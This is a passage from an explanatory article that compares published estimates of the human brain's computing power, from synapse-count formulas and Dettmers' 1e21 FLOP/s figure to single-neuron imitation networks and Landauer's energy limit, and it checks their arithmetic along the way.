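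Actual prices were close to what the formula predicted. Carlsmith's 2020 report gives the V100 graphics chip's speed as about 1e14 FLOP/s and its price as about $10,000, so $1 million would have bought about 1e16 FLOP/s. This comparison makes the formula look somewhat more accurate than it was, because the V100 reaches that speed only with low-precision arithmetic and the price excludes the equipment that connects the chips. The printed forecast for $1 million, however, was too optimistic by a factor of about 100.

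### Simulations at human scale

In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) have since simulated a spiking network as large as the human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, on 14,012 graphics chips. The simulation ran 65 times slower than real time when neurons fired about 7 times per second on average, and about 119 times slower at 30 times per second. The running time less than doubled while the firing rate rose about fourfold, so much of the running time did not depend on the number of spikes. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes a run of the same size, gives one likely reason: the program updated the neurons every millisecond whether or not they fired.

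*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) raised the number of simulated synapses to 100 trillion and sustained 2.4e16 FLOP/s on 18,432 nodes of China's LineShine supercomputer. That figure falls inside Carlsmith's range, but it is not an estimate of what a brain requires, because Feng and colleagues do not say how many seconds of brain activity they simulated. If the program ran slower than real time, matching a brain's speed would take proportionally more FLOP/s.

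The run is better evidence about hardware. Each node has a peak speed of about 1.2e14 FLOP/s, so together the nodes could in theory perform 2.2e18 FLOP/s, and the simulation used about 1% of that. Delivering a spike takes little arithmetic but requires fetching data from scattered places in memory. The average message between processes held only 357 bytes, but network links of this kind work efficiently with messages of several thousand bytes. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise conclude that the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains are memory and the connections between chips, not processing power.

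Feng and colleagues used MRI scans to estimate how many neurons each small volume contains and how strongly the volumes connect, then drew the individual connections at random. Their model's neurons simply fire when the voltage reaches a threshold, and its synapses never change, so it cannot learn. Zanichelli and colleagues describe human-scale runs as feasibility tests. Neither project copied an actual person's brain. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts emulation of a human brain a few decades away.

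Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate the computation for a mouse brain. They allow 300,000 FLOP/s per neuron for a model that treats the neuron as a single point and 4 million for one with five compartments. At the same rates, 86 billion human neurons would need about 3e16 and 3e17 FLOP/s. Both totals are below the roadmap's 1e18, and the higher one is just above the top of Carlsmith's range. The comparison is rough because human neurons may need more computation than mouse neurons.

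### When detail misleads

The roadmap's figures rise with every level of detail, but a more detailed model does not necessarily give a better estimate of how much computing a system does. Counting the V100's transistors overstates its speed by a factor of 200,000, and modelling the electrons inside each transistor would overstate it even more.

Sandberg and Bostrom accept the principle, pointing out that a program emulating an old computer copies what its processor and memory do, and that simulating the electronics as well would be inefficient. People know which level of a computer to emulate because engineers designed the levels. Nobody knows which level is enough for the brain, and better measurements may not settle it. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor. Although they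 could observe and alter every part of the chip, the methods did not reveal how it processes information.

The V100 example does not prove that the brain needs little computing power, because a model at the wrong level can fall short, as Carlsmith also recognises. A model that tracked only the average activity in each region of the V100 would need very little computing power, but it could not do the chip's arithmetic. The roadmap's model of groups of neurons could fail in the same way if the timing of individual spikes matters.

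### The AI Impacts list

An often-quoted range for the brain, 1e12 to 1e28 FLOP/s, comes from AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. Most of the estimates behind it come from a table in the roadmap's appendix. AI Impacts did not review them and said that some did not look credible even at first glance. The range therefore shows the spread of published estimates rather than the values the evidence allows.

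The highest figure, 1e28, is a 2006 estimate by the physicist Jack Tuszynski that treats the microtubules inside neurons as computing elements that can switch every nanosecond. Carlsmith lists the same work at 1e21 FLOP/s, ten million times lower. The roadmap lists Tuszynski's memory estimate as 8e19 bits. If each bit switched 1e9 times per second, the total would be 8e28, which is much closer to the roadmap's figure than to Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's 1e21 may be a mistake, or it may come from a different step in Tuszynski's calculation. The two reports also give different figures for an estimate by the philosopher Paul Thagard, who counted proteins as processors. It is 1e23 in the roadmap and 1e21 in Carlsmith's report.

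A simple check reveals problems in other entries. One, from an author named Seitz, assumes at least 50 billion neurons, 20,000 synapses per neuron and 40 spikes per second. These inputs give more than 1e16 synaptic operations per second, but the table lists 2e12, the result you get by leaving out the synapses. Another entry lists 1.2e18 FLOP/s, based on 1,200 FLOPs for each of 1e15 compartments running the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. That model usually takes 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond, which would make the total 1.2e21.

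Apart from the microtubule and protein estimates, no value printed in the appendix table exceeds about 1e18. Many of the remaining estimates come from the same multiplication, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

### One method, many authors

Five of the estimates in Carlsmith's review have a lot in common. They come from the computer scientists Ralph Merkle and Alan Dix, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Bostrom, who published his ten years before the roadmap. The last column shows each estimate recalculated with an average firing rate of one spike per second.

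| Author | Synapses | Spikes per second | Operations or bits per spike | Result | At 1 spike per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle (1989) | 1e15 | 10 | 1 | 1e16 | 1e15 |
| Freitas (1996) | 1e13 | 10 | 1 | 1e14 | 1e13 |
| Bostrom (1998) | 5e14 | 100 | 5 | 2.5e17 | 2.5e15 |
| Dix (2005) | 1e14 | 100 | 1 | 1e16 | 1e14 |
| Tegmark (2017) | 1e15 | 1 | 1 | 1e15 | 1e15 |

If they also used the same synapse count, all five estimates would agree to within a factor of five. Kurzweil's 1999 estimate has the same form. Agreement among these estimates is not independent confirmation, because they all assume, without testing it, that an arriving spike counts as only a few operations.

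Merkle also made an estimate without directly counting spikes and synapses. He calculated the energy needed to send a spike a given distance and the number of synapses along the way, and got about 2e15 operations per second. This is a partly independent check on the number of spikes that arrive, but not on how much computation each one represents.

### Converting from TEPS

AI Impacts made its own estimate by the communication method. In AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, the brain's synapses play the part of the links in a network, and a spike arriving at a synapse counts as one traversed edge:

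- 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18e14 to 6.4e14 TEPS

To convert this to FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared TEPS with FLOP/s in eight supercomputers. The median ratio was 1.9 billion TEPS per 1e12 FLOP/s, or about 530 FLOPs per traversed edge, which implies about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s for the brain. The AI Impacts page lists the ratio as 1.7 billion, the mean of the eight machines, but its calculation uses the median. Using the mean would raise the result by only about 12%.

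Whether brains share supercomputers' ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS matters much more, and AI Impacts says it did not investigate this. Assuming they do means assigning about 530 FLOPs to every arriving spike, whereas Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. With his range, the same TEPS figures give about 2e13 to 6e16 FLOP/s. The conversion is thus another version of the synapse count, with a higher number of FLOPs per spike that comes from the design of supercomputers rather than from the brain.

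The ratio may be too high for the brain. Engineers created the TEPS benchmark because supercomputers had become much better at arithmetic than at moving data, whereas the brain seems to devote a lot of its resources to communication. AI Impacts estimates that at least 10% of the brain's energy goes to sending signals, and axons take up a substantial share of its mass. But if neurons do a lot of computing between signals, the brain's ratio could be as high as the supercomputers' or higher.

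The TEPS figure is more useful without the conversion. AI Impacts interprets it as a lower bound on the communication a computer would need to simulate the brain's individual connections and spikes. Sequoia, the fastest machine on the benchmark in 2014, reached 2.3e13 TEPS, just inside the brain's estimated range. But the benchmark is an imperfect stand-in for the brain because its networks average 32 links per point, whereas a neuron has several thousand.

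## Dettmers' 2015 estimate and the case for higher numbers

Most of the estimates described so far assign only a few operations to each arriving spike, so they would all be too low if neurons did much more with their inputs than add them up. Deep learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued that neurons do much more in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* (2015). He put the brain's computing power at 1.075e21 FLOP/s, about 10,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range, and regarded this as a lower bound.

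### Computation in the dendrites

In the simplest models, a neuron's dendrites (its input fibres) are passive cables that carry inputs to the cell body, which adds them up. Real dendrites also contain channels that open when the local voltage rises. If enough inputs arrive close together on one branch, the channels can produce a dendritic spike, a local pulse that travels towards the cell body and may set off an ordinary spike there. The same number of inputs scattered over many branches might have no such effect.

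NMDA receptors, which sit at many synapses, similarly let charged particles into the cell only if a chemical signal arrives while the voltage nearby is already raised, so the effect of one input depends on neighbouring inputs. Neuroscientists call this processing of signals in the branches, before they reach the cell body, dendritic computation.

Dettmers compared a neuron to a convolutional network, an artificial network that recognises images by applying small grids of weights, called filters, across a picture. He likened the spread of charge through the dendrites to the filtering step, and a dendritic spike to max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest of several neighbouring values. He concluded that a neuron is about as complex as a convolutional network with two filtering layers.

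### The calculation

Takayuki Muranushi, who commented on the post, wrote out Dettmers' multiplication factor by factor:

- 10,000 synapses × 5 time-steps = 50,000
- 50 dendrites × 5 branches × 5 time-steps = 1,250
- 50,000 × 1,250 × 200 spikes per second × 8.6e10 neurons = 1.075e21 FLOP/s

The five time-steps represent how long charge lingers in a neuron. Dettmers had no direct biological figure for this. He reasoned that people need about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video, and chose five.

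Dettmers' result is so high mainly because of his firing rate and the computation he assigns to each arriving spike. His rate of 200 spikes per second is 200 times Carlsmith's highest value, and evidence from the brain's energy supply rules out an average anywhere near it. His numbers give 5 × 1,250 = 6,250 FLOPs per arriving spike, compared with at most 100 in Carlsmith's main calculation. The formula implies 8.6e14 synapses, which is within Carlsmith's range, although Dettmers himself gives the brain's total as only 1e13.

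Dettmers also believed that the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computing, and he estimated filter sizes for its two main types of cell. He did not print separate totals for them, but his method gives the following:

| Cell type | Number of cells | Synapses × time-steps | Filter size | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for all cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granule cells | 5e10 | 15 × 5 | 3 × 4 × 5 | 9e5 | 4.5e16 |
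| Purkinje cells | 1e8 | 100,000 × 5 | 10 × 1,000 × 5 | 5e12 | 5e20 |

Purkinje cells make up about one in 860 of the brain's neurons but account for nearly all of this total, because Dettmers multiplies a cell's number of synapses by its number of branches. A cell with ten times as many of each therefore needs a hundred times the computation.

The neuroscientist Witali Dunin-Barkowski objected in the comments that 1e21 operations per second for about 1e11 neurons means 1e10 for a typical neuron, though most neurons are tiny granule cells. He estimated that a granule cell has about 505 connections, counting inputs and outputs, and fires about ten times per second on average, which comes to fewer than 1e4 operations per second.

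### Adding or multiplying

Dettmers' formula multiplies synapses by branches, which counts a separate calculation for every pair of a synapse and a branch, even though each synapse sits on only one branch. A commenter named Herbert suggested processing the branches once per time-step, for all the inputs combined. This would add the two terms in the formula instead of multiplying them, giving 51,250 rather than 62.5 million and lowering the total to about 9e17 FLOP/s. Muranushi proposed a smaller change, storing and reusing intermediate results, and got 4.4e19 FLOP/s.

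In *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* (2021), Steven Byrnes made the same objection as Herbert and added two more. A program can keep a running record of the neuron's state and update it, rather than go back over five past time-steps for every synapse and branch. And most synapses are silent at any given moment, so there is little to compute for them. Together these changes cut Dettmers' figure by a factor of about 50,000, which would bring it to roughly 2e16. Byrnes asked readers not to treat the result as his own estimate, since he was arguing only against 1e21 and otherwise deferred to Carlsmith. In December 2025 he added a note saying he was more confident in this argument than ever.

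Dettmers conceded to Herbert that the point was a real problem for his model, but said he needed a model with discrete steps to compare neurons with deep learning, and he considered the approximation fair. Another commenter, Anton, raised the same objection as the V100 example, that modelling a chip's transistors overstates its speed. Dettmers called this "quite right", but replied that a brain may have to do a lot of apparently useless processing to arrive at something useful. He also told commenters that he would correct the mathematics, but the post still gives 1.075e21.

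Carlsmith also argues that dendritic computation need not add many FLOPs, because dendrites form a tree. Suppose a neuron receives 1,000 inputs, adding each one takes 1 FLOP, and computing the response to the sum takes 10. Without dendritic computation, the neuron needs 1,010 FLOPs. Now suppose the inputs are spread over ten branches, each of which adds its 100 inputs and computes its own 10-FLOP response. The cell body then adds the ten results and responds to their sum. The total is 1,000 + 100 + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs, 11% more than without dendritic computation.

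This argument works if a program has to update the branches about as often as the synapses, but not if it has to update every branch at every time-step and the synapses only when spikes arrive. If each of the 1,000 synapses receives one spike per second, adding the inputs takes 1,000 FLOP/s. Updating ten branches every millisecond, at 10 FLOPs each, takes 100,000 FLOP/s. The branches would then need a hundred times as much computation as the synapses. How much dendrites add to the estimate therefore depends on how often a program has to recalculate their state, which neuroscientists have not settled.

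### Dettmers' forecast

Dettmers used his estimate to argue that a technological singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, was unlikely this century. He began with Tianhe-2, then the fastest supercomputer, which ran at 5.8e14 FLOP/s on a benchmark that involves moving a lot of data. Reaching his estimate of 1.075e21 FLOP/s would take 21 doublings. He projected that this would happen in 2037 if progress followed Moore's law, in 2053 if speed doubled every 1.8 years, and in 2078 if it doubled every three years. The 2037 date assumes a doubling every year, but Moore's law usually means a doubling every two years, which would give 2057. Dettmers thought dates after 2080 were more realistic.

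Replacing the disputed multiplication with addition would remove about ten of the 21 doublings and make the three dates earlier by about 10, 18 and 31 years.

Dettmers called his estimate a lower bound because it leaves out learning, glia, signalling by proteins and changes in gene activity, among other things. But a model that leaves things out can still use more computation than a task requires. Dettmers thought it naive to expect algorithms much more efficient than the brain's, because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to optimise an organ that uses so much energy. Byrnes replied that replacing complex biology does not necessarily take much computation. For example, a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code, although neurons do it with circuits that have baffled neuroscientists for generations.

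Dettmers' later statements were more pessimistic. In a reply dated November 2017, he wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was at least a century away. By 2021, according to Byrnes, Dettmers believed that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers". He expected hardware to improve by at most a factor of 100 before it reached physical limits.

In December 2025 Dettmers published "Why AGI Will Not Happen", followed in January 2026 by "Use Agents or Be Left Behind?", a guide to automating one's own work with AI agents. The two posts are consistent, since an AI system can be very useful without matching everything a person does. But today's systems do a great deal of skilled intellectual work, probably with far less than 1e21 FLOP/s, so that figure is not a lower bound on the computing power such work requires.

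### Imitating a single neuron

A few years after Dettmers' post, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured a neuron's complexity more directly. They fed realistic patterns of input spikes to a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron, a large cell in the cortex, and trained artificial networks to predict the model's output spikes to the millisecond. Accurate predictions required a network with seven layers. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the neuron model, a much smaller network was enough, which suggests that these receptors cause much of the complexity.

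The large network had about 1e7 parameters. If each one is used in one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, imitating the neuron takes 2e10 FLOP/s. Doing the same for 1e11 neurons would take 2e21 FLOP/s, twice Dettmers' figure.

Carlsmith gave this result little weight. Like the retinal results, it does not show that a smaller network would fail. Applying it to the whole brain is also a problem, because layer 5 pyramidal cells are unusually large and most of the brain's neurons are small granule cells.

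Later work found much smaller networks that do the same job. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that Beniaguev's network was large because its design did not suit the task. That network had to work out each prediction from a long stretch of past input, whereas a neuron carries its recent history in its voltage and chemistry. Their ELM neuron instead has memory units that fade at different speeds. Every millisecond, a small network updates the memory units based on their current contents and the new inputs.

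They tested it on Beniaguev's data, which has 1,278 input channels, and kept his threshold for a good imitation, a score of 0.991. The score is the probability that a model gives a higher spike prediction to a random moment with a spike than to a random moment without one. All the models in the table reached the threshold. The FLOP/s figures again assume that a program uses every parameter once per millisecond.

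| Model | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beniaguev's network | about 10,000,000 | 2e10 | 2e21 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 5e8 | 5e19 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 1e8 | 1e19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | 1.6e7 | 1.6e18 |
| Smallest Branch-ELM reported | 5,329 | 1.1e7 | 1.1e18 |

The Branch-ELM needs less computation because it uses the tree structure that Carlsmith described. It adds up the inputs along each branch, then passes the totals to the small network. Its success suggests that processing within a branch is close to plain addition, and that most of the complexity comes from how the branches interact. Spieler and colleagues found that the model performed worse when they ignored which inputs were neighbours.

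This removes most of the support that the original experiment gave to estimates around 1e21. The total still stays above Carlsmith's range because the ELM neuron updates its whole state every millisecond, and his argument about the tree fails in that case. Even the smallest version uses about ten times the computation of the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which Carlsmith considered more detailed than necessary. If only the cortex's 1.9e10 neurons needed a model of that size, the total would be about 2e17.

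The figure could be too low. A stricter standard for a good imitation would require a larger model, and the imitated cell is itself a simulation that may leave out things real neurons do. The ELM neuron also does not reproduce how a neuron learns. The figure could also be too high, because nobody has shown that a brain's abilities depend on the exact millisecond of each spike.

Complex neurons could still be worthwhile if a brain built from them needs fewer neurons. Spieler and colleagues tested single ELM neurons, each with about 100,000 parameters, on deciding whether a path connects two dots in an image. The neurons received the image's roughly 16,000 pixels one at a time and were right 77% of the time. A standard Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, failed to learn the task. The comparison is weak evidence about real neurons because these ELM neurons were much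 larger than the ones that imitated a cortical cell. Spieler and colleagues also warn against using it to draw conclusions about real neurons.

Researchers have since connected ELM neurons into networks. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) varies the number of neurons and the number of memory units per neuron independently, making it possible to test whether extra computation is more useful inside neurons or in additional ones.

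### The energy ceiling

The limit method, which starts from the brain's energy supply, needs no assumption about what neurons compute. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, equal to Boltzmann's constant × the absolute temperature × the natural logarithm of 2. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is about 3e-21 joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second:

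- 20 joules per second ÷ 3e-21 joules per erasure = about 7e21 erasures per second

Sandberg's published figure is higher, at 1.6e22, but it looks like a mistake. For a 20-watt brain, it implies a minimum of only about 1.3e-21 joules per erasure, less than half the correct value at body temperature.

The brain almost certainly erases far fewer bits than this. Lennie's figure of 2.2e9 ATP molecules per spike corresponds to about 2e-10 joules, or 6e10 times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Even if one spike reaches 10,000 synapses, the brain uses enough energy per synapse to erase about 6 million bits.

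A limit on erasures limits FLOP/s only if each FLOP has to erase some information. An ordinary chip carries out each FLOP through many simpler logic operations, most of which discard information. If a FLOP erased 32 bits, for example, 7e21 erasures per second would allow only about 2e20 FLOP/s, less than Dettmers' estimate. But Landauer's principle sets no minimum number of erasures per FLOP, because a computer can in theory calculate reversibly, keeping enough information to run every step backwards.

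The limit applies to what the brain itself does, and a detailed simulation of the brain could take far more computation. The roadmap's estimate of 1e22 FLOP/s for a simulation at the electrophysiology level could therefore be right even though it exceeds the limit. However, it would be surprising if a computer needed that much to match the brain's abilities, because it would be doing more operations than the brain could perform even if each one erased only a single bit.

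Carlsmith similarly thinks it unlikely that matching the brain requires more FLOP/s than the energy limit suggests, though he does not consider the argument conclusive. Several but not all of the experts he consulted were quite confident in arguments of this kind, some of which do not depend directly on Landauer's principle.
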